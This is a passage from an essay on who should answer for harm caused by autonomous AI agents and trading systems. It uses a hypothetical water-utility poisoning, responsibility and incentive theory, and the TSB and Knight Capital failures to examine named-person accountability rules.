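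The appointment meets only half of Kiener's condition, because it obliges the manager to guard against unsafe water but does not make her a cause of anything. If she had taken over on Thursday morning and had set none of the limits, she would hardly have contributed to the illnesses. She could still accept the duty to answer, because she would be involved in running the agents, and the statute could make accepting it a term of the job. She would then have to get most of the explanation from her predecessor.

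The condition also applies to many other people. The engineers who wrote the agent's software, the testers and the safety consultants may all have contributed to the harm, and all had obligations to guard against it. In Kiener's view each of them is fully answerable, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This abundance is also a problem, because in practice nobody can question all these people, and picking one of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

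Someone who accepts an appointment beforehand gives outsiders permission to hold her answerable, so they do not treat her arbitrarily when they do. On this account, the law identifies one person for the households to turn to, among many who already owe an answer, rather than creating responsibility out of nothing.

In one of Kiener's examples, the condition seems to apply to too few people. Dan's settings make a self-driving car speed up. If they had not, a malfunction in a backup safety system that Carol designed would have done so. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable for the accident, because Carol's system played no part in it. But a regulator would want to ask Carol about that system before it causes an accident. A duty to answer that comes with a post can cover her too, because it does not depend on having caused harm.

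### Setting limits as the duty itself

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) tie the duty to the work that such a manager does every week. Their first premise is that people's roles, such as driver or surgeon, oblige them to guard against the harms that their activities impose on others. The second is that the limits and priorities a person sets for an AI agent express what her role commits her to. The third is that someone who runs an agent guards against harm only by setting and revising those limits and checking what the agent does. If all three are true, a manager fulfills her duty by doing this work.

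This gives an inquiry a standard to apply. In their example, a research leader has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. It quietly cuts a student off from supervision by declining one meeting after another. The useful questions are whether the leader's instructions protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she checked often enough for the risks involved. It would be pointless to ask whether she foresaw each refusal, since she delegated the work so that she wouldn't have to look at each one.

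The manager would face the same questions about her pressure limits and her Monday inspections. If she had skipped the inspections, she could be at fault in the ordinary way. If the agent had broken a limit because its software failed to enforce it, the supplier would have to answer for it. Neither happened in the case as described, so she gives her account and nobody blames her.

The weakest premise is that nothing is required of the manager beyond setting the agent's limits. Water engineers also guard against contamination without instructing an agent, by replacing old joints, fitting relief valves and warning households not to drink the water. A manager who set perfect limits but ignored a leaking joint would not have done her duty.

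Baum and colleagues qualify the premise in two ways. First, they mean only that nothing more is required of the appointed person in that particular role, and other people have their own duties. Someone else may be in charge of the joints. That is a fair answer, although at a small utility the same person might do both jobs. Second, they say that the oversight has to be genuine, and that if nobody can properly oversee a system, the duty is to postpone deploying it. This saves the premise by broadening oversight to include the decision whether to deploy. But if refusing to run an agent is one way of setting its limits, the claim that nothing else is required rules out very little.

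The stretch matters especially for an appointed officer. The research leader chose her AI secretary and can switch it off, but the operations manager may have inherited 1,200 agents from a board that likes the savings, and the invented statute gives her no power to refuse them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may constrain the limits a person can set. They also leave harm from interactions among agents for later work, and there could be a lot of it with 1,200 agents on one network.

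A more modest premise, that setting limits is a large part of guarding against harm, would support most of the same conclusion. The manager would still have to answer for the limits, and the inquiry could also ask her about the joint.

Their account also casts doubt on whether she was careful. They think that agents now in use probably do not meet their conditions for effective oversight, and that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. It is hard to oversee an agent by reading its logs on Mondays if it can pick up a habit on Tuesday and make people ill by Thursday. Perhaps she, or whoever had the authority, should not have let the agent keep learning.

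### Tracing responsibility to those who deploy

Several writers use this sort of reasoning to deny that machines create a gap at all. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military AI, attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also denies that autonomous systems necessarily produce one. It adds that developers who often cannot predict a system's decisions must think even harder about what could go wrong. Nobody could have predicted the bursts at the pumping station, but somebody connected a learning agent to the water supply knowing that it would acquire behaviors nobody had tested.

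This diagnosis is right in many cases. For example, asking who gave OpenAI's agent access to the open internet before the Medicare breach doesn't require a theory of learning machines.

It does not settle the manager's case, though. Suppose the agents cause far fewer illnesses than the human operators they replaced, and would do worse if the utility stopped them learning. Then deploying them was a good decision, the people who made it did nothing wrong, and there is still nobody to blame for the harm. Matthias allowed for this. A society may adopt a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, and when an accident is nobody's fault, it shares the cost, for instance through insurance.

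Tracing leads to the people who can explain why the risk was worth taking, and they may be much more senior than the named manager. Matthias has since pointed further up, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Whether every gap needs closing

It may not be so bad if nobody deserves blame for the sixty illnesses. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era* (2022) asks what would be wrong with a future in which no one could be blamed for harm caused by AI, though it grants that people may still want to blame someone. Danaher has gone further since he quoted Sparrow. In a 2022 article on tragic choices, he argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions are wrong whichever option is chosen, and whoever makes them faces guilt and other people's anger. Leaving such decisions to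 a machine can spare people both.

In a severe drought, for example, the utility might have to cut off water to either a care home or a housing estate. A supervisor who chose the care home might never get over it. If an agent chooses, nobody on the night shift has to, but the agent needs some way of ranking the two. Whoever wrote or approved that ranking faced the same tragic choice earlier, with more time to think. The residents' families will want to know how that person decided.

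Nobody at the pumping station faced a tragic choice, because the agent was only saving electricity. It is fair not to blame the manager for what followed. But if she didn't have to answer questions about it either, no one would owe an explanation to the sixty people whose water made them ill.

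## Why name a person and not only the company

The sixty people who fell ill could sue the utility, which has more money than its operations manager and kept the savings on electricity. A regulator can also demand an explanation from it. A legislature might therefore leave the manager out and make the company pay for every failure. But nobody inside the company has £50 million at stake, even though the company does, and this weakens the case for relying on that potential loss to make the company look after its own sensors.

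### Many hands

Many people probably contributed to the treatment works having only one chlorine sensor. An engineer drew the design, a project manager cut the spare sensor to save money, a committee approved the result, and several later managers inherited it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to what an organisation does, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome.

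Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, rejects two easy responses to these failures. In the first, the head of the organisation announces that she takes responsibility, but in politics this usually does her little harm and often ends the search for whoever made the mistakes. In the second, the law holds only the organisation responsible. This treats everyone who works there as equally to blame or equally excused, and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms. Thompson accepts fining organisations, but not as a substitute for holding individuals responsible.

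Thompson (2017) thinks that investigators give up on individuals too soon. *Designing Responsibility* answers the usual excuses. A project manager who cut a spare sensor may say that somebody else would have cut it if she hadn't. This may be true, but everybody else could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. A director may say that he had never heard of the sensor, but he can still be responsible if he should have known that projects under pressure to save money tend to lose their safeguards. It also helps to ask a specific question, because "Who decided that one sensor was enough?" may have a good answer even when "Who caused the poisoning?" does not.

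Thompson cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an inquiry that avoided such questions. The commission declined to blame individuals, and its report listed "information was not shared" among the failures of management. Anyone who wanted to redesign the offices concerned would have needed to know who had failed to share the information, even if that person deserved no punishment.

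The mistakes that an inquiry can attribute to individuals often add up to much less than the harm. Thompson's remedy is to designate particular people as overseers after a failure. They monitor the organisation's structure and make or recommend changes, and if they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure. This resembles a named-human requirement, except that Thompson wants new posts rather than extra duties for existing managers. He admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people. He also sees that overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people tend to get inside knowledge from friends in the organisation.

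### Ten people and one precaution

Thompson mostly discusses what happens after a failure. Economists have reached a similar conclusion by asking who has a reason to prevent failures.

A £100,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a £50 million failure from 2% to 1% saves an expected £500,000 (1% of £50 million). Anyone who bore the whole loss would buy it.

If ten people instead share the loss equally, each would save £50,000, so none of them will pay £100,000 alone. They can solve this by splitting the bill, since each then pays £10,000 to save £50,000. But they cannot split the effort of care that nobody else can see, such as reading a log properly instead of skimming it, so each person who takes that care makes the full effort herself and gets a tenth of the benefit.

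The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Write x for the team's output, aᵢ for the effort of member i, vᵢ(aᵢ) for what that effort costs her, and sᵢ(x) for her share of the output. The team does best if she keeps working until a little more effort would add only as much to output as it costs her:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Left to herself, she stops when a little more effort would add only as much to her own share as it costs her:

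sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, which means that she keeps the whole of each extra pound. Every other member would have to keep the whole of it too, but there is only one pound to hand out. So no way of dividing all the output among the members will get the right effort from everyone. Border gives this short derivation in *Moral hazard in teams* and warns that it covers only smooth sharing rules. The theorem also covers rules with sudden jumps, but the proof for those is longer.

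Holmström's way out is an outsider. The members agree to surrender everything to the outsider if output falls even slightly short, so anyone who slacks risks her whole share. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that a team can manage without the outsider if its members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. When output falls short, the team picks one member at random, punishes her heavily and divides the proceeds among the others. Rasmusen calls this a "scapegoat" contract. (A "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one lucky member, works in more cases still.)

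A named manager differs from Rasmusen's scapegoat because everybody knows in advance who she is. In his lottery, any of the ten people might be punished, so all ten take care. If the law names one of them, the other nine have no more reason to take care than before. She therefore needs the authority to make them take care, which the invented statute does not give her.

Suppose the named manager would lose £1 million after a failure, counting fines and lost earnings. The precaution saves her 1% of that, or £10,000. She would need £10 million at stake to break even if she paid the £100,000 herself. But the utility would pay, and she would only have to ask, which might mean some evenings spent on the business case and an unpleasant meeting with the finance director. If she values that effort at less than £10,000, a personal stake of one-fiftieth of the loss is enough to make her ask, and the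 utility spends £100,000 to save £500,000.

### What a company cannot do to its own staff

The utility could create such a stake itself by offering the manager a bonus for a safe year and threatening to dismiss her after a bad one. It would want to do this if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. The state would then have no obvious reason to punish her as well.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state has a reason to punish an employee as well as her company only if it can impose a harsher penalty on her than her employer can. It often can, because an employee who loses her job may find another, and an employer who sues her may never find her assets, while the state can threaten to jail her unless she pays.

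In one example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can reduce the chance of an accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which costs him $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The employee will take the job only if it leaves him at least $30,000 after the cost of his effort, and the most his firm can do to punish him after an accident is withhold his pay.

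To leave a careful employee with $30,000, the firm has to promise to pay $32,323 if there is no accident. A careless employee collects that 96% of the time, which is worth $31,030 on average and takes no effort, so the employee chooses to be careless.

Now suppose the state adds a fine of $100,000. The firm has to raise the wage to $33,333 to compensate the employee for the risk of being fined. Being careless is now worth only $28,000 to him, while taking care is worth $30,000, so he takes care.

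The firm gains from this despite paying the higher wage, because its expected cost per employee, including accident liability, falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce it to $37,000 by deducting the employee's fine from the firm's liability. Without that deduction, the firm pays for part of the harm twice, once in damages and once in wages, and its product costs more than it should.

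A larger penalty on the company would not have the same effect as a personal one. A firm that already pays for all the harm is doing everything it can to make its staff careful, and a larger penalty would not give it more power over them. The model assumes that the firm can pay. A small utility that would go bankrupt after paying £10 million towards a £50 million failure has less reason to prevent the other £40 million of harm, so the case for a personal penalty is stronger there than in the model.

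Polinsky and Shavell prove that personal fines add nothing if the state can take no more from an employee than the firm can. This may be the case for a highly paid executive with a large bonus at risk.

### Who really pays the fine

A company can undo the effect of a personal penalty by promising to reimburse it. If the utility indemnifies the manager in full, she loses the £10,000 incentive to ask for the precaution. If an insurance policy covers nine-tenths of her loss, the precaution is worth only £1,000 to her, which may not be enough for her to raise it with the finance director.

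Polinsky and Shavell would allow both insurance and indemnity, provided that the employee's and the firm's penalties add up to the whole harm. The two parties then pay for any accident that results from weakening the employee's incentive, so they will weaken it only if relieving the employee of risk is worth more to them than those accidents cost. But regulators do not usually set the two penalties to add up to the harm, and a failure can do the public far more harm than the company ever pays for. In that case an indemnity can benefit both the company and the manager at the public's expense, which is a good reason to forbid it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, bars most firms from paying a fine that it imposes on one of their staff, and bars insurance against such fines. Neither rule stops a firm from paying the employee's lawyers, but an indemnity is no help against a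 prison sentence.

A higher salary, by contrast, doesn't change how much the manager could lose. If she has a 1% chance of losing £1 million, she may want another £10,000 a year to take the job, but she gets that money whether or not anything fails.

### Asking for too much

The incentive that makes the manager ask for a sensible precaution can also make her ask for a foolish one. With the first precaution in place, a consultant offers a further safeguard that costs £2 million and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The utility should turn it down, because it would reduce the utility's expected loss by only £250,000. But it would also reduce the manager's own expected loss by £5,000. If the utility will pay for the safeguard and asking costs her less than £5,000, she will demand it, because the £2 million isn't her money.

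She might also refuse to run the agents at all. That could be worse for the public if the agents prevent more illness than they cause, but no inquiry will question her about people who fell ill because a human operator was slower than the agent would have been.

The utility can refuse her request and has a £2 million incentive to do so, but refusing may be awkward once she has put the request in writing. After a failure, her memo would be evidence in her defence and against whoever turned the request down.

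A better remedy is to punish her only for fault. So far she has lost her £1 million after any failure, whatever she did. Suppose instead that she loses it only if she omitted something a careful manager would have done, and that a careful manager would take the £100,000 precaution but not add the £2 million safeguard. Without the precaution, she has a 2% chance of losing £1 million, an expected loss of £20,000. If she takes it, she loses nothing even if the failure happens. The precaution is now worth £20,000 to her instead of £10,000, and the safeguard is worth nothing to her.

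Polinsky and Shavell recommend this combination, in which the employee pays only if negligent and the firm pays for all harm, so that the firm's prices still reflect the damage it does. They also favour a fault standard for prison, because if the threat of prison prevents negligence, no one has to be imprisoned.

All of this depends on courts judging care correctly. If courts wrongly blame the careful manager for one failure in five, she still faces an expected loss of 1% × 1/5 × £1 million, or £2,000. The £2 million safeguard would halve that, so she will ask for it if asking costs her less than £1,000. The pressure to take excessive precautions therefore returns, though it is weaker than before, and it is stronger for anyone who dislikes risk. Courts may well make this mistake, because after sixty people have fallen ill, a judge may struggle to believe that leaving out a safeguard was reasonable.

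### Rats in Baltimore

American food and drug law comes close to punishing executives regardless of what they did. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship misbranded drugs or adulterated food, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone knew of the violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a Buffalo company that repackaged drugs, even though the jury had not convicted the company.

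*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. A colleague told him that the vice-president in charge of the area was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned, conditions had improved but there were still rodents. Park testified that he did not see what more he could usefully have done.

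The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. This rule is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine. It is not quite liability without fault, because an officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but relying on capable subordinates is not usually a defense. Park's fines totaled $250, but the penalties can be heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, though prosecutors did not claim that the producers knew the eggs were contaminated.

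Britain chose a gentler standard for its bankers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament legislated for after the 2008 financial crisis, has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. She must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that her part of the business complies with the rules, and the regulator has to prove that she did not. (Under the Automated Vehicles Act the nominee has to prove her own diligence.)

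In the chlorine case, a prosecutor relying on *Park* would need to show little more than that the operations manager had the authority to require a second sensor and that the water was unsafe. A regulator relying on "reasonable steps" would also have to show that a competent manager would have asked about the sensor.

### The questions nobody asked at TSB

The Prudential Regulation Authority applied the reasonable-steps test to a technology executive in 2023. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had split from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computers. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system, which its technology subsidiary SABIS would build and operate. TSB moved over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred safely, but many customers could not access their accounts online or by telephone, and the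 branches also had problems. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2023) says that 1.9 million customers were affected and that TSB did not resolve everything until December.

Many people had worked on TSB's migration, but it was easy to tell whom to question. Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the programme and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He was also listed in the bank's risk register as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its systems unstable.

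SABIS relied on 85 suppliers of its own, with which TSB had no contracts. On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. Three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed that they were ready, and the fourth did so by 10 April. All but one of these confirmations mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. On 17 April Abarca told the board in writing that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memorandum recommending going ahead ran to 972 pages, but SABIS's letter was not in the board's papers.

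The regulator found that he had not asked enough questions. He never checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically or merely passed them on. He knew that work was outstanding but did not request an updated confirmation before the board's decision on 18 April. In the preceding months, SABIS had launched a few smaller services for TSB, including mobile banking and cash machines, and each had run into problems. He did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could manage the rest.

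The regulator did not find Abarca dishonest or reckless, and he had been instrumental in postponing the migration once, in 2017. But he had also been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB. That experience equipped him to question SABIS, but it may also have made it harder for him to doubt its answers. The regulator did not make that point about him personally, but it found that the bank as a whole relied too much on SABIS because both belonged to Sabadell.

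Abarca's case is more like Park's than the different standards suggest. Both men accepted an assurance that someone else was handling the matter, though both had reason to doubt it. The authorities had written to Park about rodents at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse the year before they inspected the one in Baltimore.

The regulator set Abarca's fine at 15% of his £777,356.86 income for the tax year, which came to £116,600. He settled early for a 30% discount and paid £81,620. The regulator had fined the bank £27 million in December 2022, reduced to £18.9 million on settlement. With the FCA's share, the bank's fine came to £48.65 million, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* adds that TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

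Abarca's fine was £81,620, less than six weeks' income. By the calculation used for the water utility, a precaution that cut the chance of failure by one percentage point would have saved him £816 in expected fines. TSB could probably have taken more than the fine from him by withholding a bonus, so on Polinsky and Shavell's test the fine itself added little. If the prospect of such a case worries other executives, the publicity and the risk to their careers are more likely reasons. The regulator published its findings under Abarca's name five years after the weekend in question, and most people who want a senior post at another British bank need a regulator's approval.

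### Has the regime changed how bankers behave?

When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is good evidence that firms take the regime seriously, but weak evidence about conduct, because the firms were describing their own behaviour to their regulator.

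Enforcement figures do not depend on what firms say about themselves, but they are hard to interpret. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime* cites FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. That number could mean that bankers were behaving badly, or that the regime had made it easier to work out whom to investigate. It cannot show whether the regime reduced misconduct.

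A proper test would track something like customer complaints or system failures, and compare firms under the regime with similar firms outside it. Insurers joined in December 2018, more than two and a half years after banks, so the two groups could be compared over that period. But any difference would be hard to attribute to the regime, because banks were also adapting to many other new rules after the crisis, and insurers are not much like banks.

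TSB's migration took place two years into the regime, and a named person was responsible for the risk that materialised. The failure shows that someone can know exactly what they are responsible for and still not ask the obvious question. One failure doesn't show that the regime is useless, because nobody can count the migrations that nervous executives postponed. On this evidence, the regime has made it clearer whom to question after a failure, but it is uncertain whether it has made failures rarer.

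The regime has been expensive. According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), the FCA estimates that compliance costs £434.5 million a year and thinks reform could cut this by about 53%. A first round of changes took effect in April 2026, and the two regulators proposed a second on 22 October, described in the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The second round mainly targets the Certification Regime, under which firms check every year that staff in roles that could do serious harm are fit for them. According to Katten, the whole regime covers about 139,000 people, and abolishing the checks would save £133 million a year.

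The regulators would keep the part that names senior managers but relax it. For some posts, including the chairs of several board committees and the head of internal audit, a firm would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) notes that the people appointed would owe the same personal duties. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that some lawyers fear the change will let in "bad apples". The National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) says the regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk.

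None of this is settled, because the consultation runs until 22 January 2027 and much of the reform needs a bill that is still before Parliament. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June 2027 and bring them into force about six months later.

The FCA proposes to abolish the function Abarca held, "Other Overall Responsibility", and have firms reassign its duties to other senior managers. The function is for the most senior person in charge of an area that no other designated function covers. The law firms' summaries disagree about whether the change would affect banks or only firms that the FCA alone regulates. If it does affect banks, a future chief information officer in his position might not be a senior manager under the regime, and the duty to question a supplier like SABIS could pass to somebody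 further from the work. The regulators say firms have used the function as a catch-all and named more senior managers than they need. When a firm names too many people, an inquiry again has to work out which of them should have questioned the supplier.

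## How having to answer changes design and operation

Making a named person accountable for an autonomous system can reduce failures only if that person changes the system or how people operate it. The reason to expect such changes is that someone who knows she will be questioned looks for questions she couldn't answer, then fixes whatever keeps her from answering them.

### Working backwards from the inquiry

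Suppose the utility's operations manager starts her job a year before the chlorine poisoning and imagines the inquiry. The regulator would ask what the agent did, minute by minute. The agent overwrites its log every week, so she tells the supplier to keep the logs. The regulator would also ask which agents can change a chlorine dose and who looks after each one. Nobody has a list of the utility's 1,200 agents, so she asks for one that names an owner for each agent.

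She would then have to explain how the utility knew that the agent was safe to install, and it has only the supplier's word for that. She therefore insists that staff test each new version on a rig with a sensor that reads too low. On the rig, the agent keeps raising the dose. She realises that she could not explain why the pump allows this, so the engineers build a maximum dose into the pump's controls.

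Alarms go to a mailbox that nobody opens at night, so the person accountable for the agents redirects the alarms to the phone of whoever is on duty. Nobody on the night shift knows how to switch an agent off, or whether they are allowed to, so she gives them a switch and written permission to use it.

The manager did all this without foreseeing a bad batch of sensors. She only had to notice that she had no answer, which helps when a machine's failures are hard to predict. But she can prepare only for questions that occur to her. She would probably have missed the pumping agent's short bursts, because few people would think to ask about their rhythm.

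The method also depends on "I didn't know" being a poor excuse, as it is for the nominee under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. The Act applies a more lenient test to senior managers, so they have less reason to spend an afternoon using the method.

Her demands would have had very different effects on the night of the poisoning. The ceiling changes the design, and it works even if everyone is asleep. Redirecting the alarm changes operation, because somebody now gets out of bed. The inventory changes neither and might have made no difference that night, though it could still lead to a change, for example if it lists no owner for the agent that runs the chlorine pump. One test of whether a demand is more than paperwork is whether the machine or any person would have acted differently that night because of it.

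### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading is a good field for applying this test because regulators there have demanded both named people and technical controls, and one major failure left a detailed public record. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The details below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, issued after investigating. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

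Knight used an automated router called SMARS, which split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once the child orders had filled the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when the parent had been filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

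In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. Its programmers reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so that a "yes" would now activate the new code. They meant to delete the Power Peg code. On 27 July, Knight began installing the new version in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

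At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many it had already filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks, and Knight accounted for over half of the trading in those stocks.

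Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts soon after the market opened. Their monitoring display sent no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

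Knight also had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight lacked safeguards in both operation and design. In operation, the SEC thought that a written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation could have prevented the incident, and that staff could have prevented it if the firm's monitoring had included the emails. In design, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and none that stopped orders when the firm as a whole had too much money at risk. The SEC wrote this with hindsight, but none of these measures required anyone to remember Power Peg.

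Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. It ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system and added a line to a checklist, but it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Anyone preparing for a regulator's interview about the loss would have expected to be asked about those other systems.

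### What the chief executive signed

Knight did have a named person. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Every year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

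Some brokers asked for someone other than the chief executive to sign the certificate. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) records proposals to name the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm instead, and complaints that the reviews would divert supervisors from other work. A chief risk officer would probably understand the controls better, but the SEC kept the chief executive because it wanted a firm's most senior management to be responsible for them. It also hoped the certificate would make a firm's business and compliance staff talk to each other.

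Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation, since a firm can have such processes and still not comply. It also accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. The chief executive had not noticed the error and believed the certificate said what the rule required. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications in a report with a similar error.

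Correct wording would have made the certificate untrue instead of defective, and would not have changed how the router behaved on 1 August.

The reviews behind the certificate were a more serious problem. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviews did not cover this either, or whether Knight needed controls over installing new code or leaving old code on its servers. Staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

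The list was incomplete. Knight was still adding important systems to it when the chief executive signed, knowing that revisions were pending. One trading desk had produced erroneous trades over several months, but the list did not include it until July 2012. Because of the errors, the staff who were supposed to evaluate the controls first had to spend much of their time correcting the description of them.

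The certificate was based on sincere answers to an easy question, whether Knight had controls. It would have been much harder to explain what would stop the router if it malfunctioned.

The SEC had seen this danger in dealings between firms. Under the rule, a broker must check for itself that a customer has proper controls and that a software developer's product works, rather than simply accept their assurances. The SEC also barred brokers from relying on risk controls that their customers had built, because customers would then "in effect, police themselves". Yet a chief executive's certificate depends on assurances from inside the firm, much as Abarca depended on SABIS's letter at TSB.

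Few chief executives can read a router's code, but any of them can ask for a demonstration. Knight's chief executive could have asked staff to exceed the $2 million limit on a test system and show that the orders stopped. The orders would have continued, and the chief executive would have learned more from the test than from the eight certifications.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its routers and its total exposure, and responded to incidents. The firm was the only respondent in the order, so the defective certificate counted against it rather than against the person who had signed it.

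### Rules that reach further into the firm

Three later sets of rules name people closer to the machine than the chief executive.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires somebody to authorise each release of a trading algorithm. In supervisory statement SS5/18 (2018), the Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined Abarca, expects the firms it oversees to have both a senior manager for algorithmic trading as a whole and an accountable owner for each algorithm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, requires lead developers to register (*Regulatory Notice 16-21*, 2016).

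| Rule | Named person | That person's task | Technical controls alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Rule 15c3-5 | Chief executive or equivalent officer | Certifies each year that the controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them | Automatic blocks on orders that look wrong or exceed credit or capital limits |
| European Commission, RTS 6 | Someone whom senior management designates | Authorises each deployment or substantial update | Preset limits, a separate test environment, a means of cancelling all orders, alerts within five seconds |
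| PRA, SS5/18 | A senior manager, and one or more owners for each algorithm | The senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading; owners answer for their algorithm's use and performance | Independent tests, a kill switch, limits on orders and positions |
| FINRA, registration | Whoever is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm, and whoever supervises that work day to day | Passes an exam and registers as a Securities Trader | None in the registration rule; separate guidance covers the testing and approval of code |

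Much of RTS 6 bears directly on what went wrong at Knight. A firm must record who made each material change to its trading software and who approved it. Someone designated by senior management must review any material change to the live system before it happens, and at Knight nobody did this for the eighth server. The system must also switch off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Power Peg would have reached any reasonable limit within seconds.

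The automatic cut-off matters more than the alert. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 per second of trading, so it would have lost about $850,000 before an alert that took the permitted five seconds. If staff had then needed two minutes to find the right switch, it would have lost another $20 million.

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that does not report to the trader to monitor it in real time. Regulators and exchanges must be able at any time to reach the people who do the monitoring, and the firm must test its out-of-hours contact procedures.

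SS5/18 deals with the same risks partly through inventories. For each risk control, the PRA expects a firm to record whether it stops trading or only sends an alert, who receives the alert and when, and who may change the setting. An honest entry for Knight's emails would have listed the recipients as "a group of staff, who do not generally read them", and a firm that had to write that down would find it hard to leave the problem unfixed. Someone less honest could hide the problem by writing "operations team", so it matters that the PRA also wants people who did not develop the algorithms to review the inventory at least once a year.

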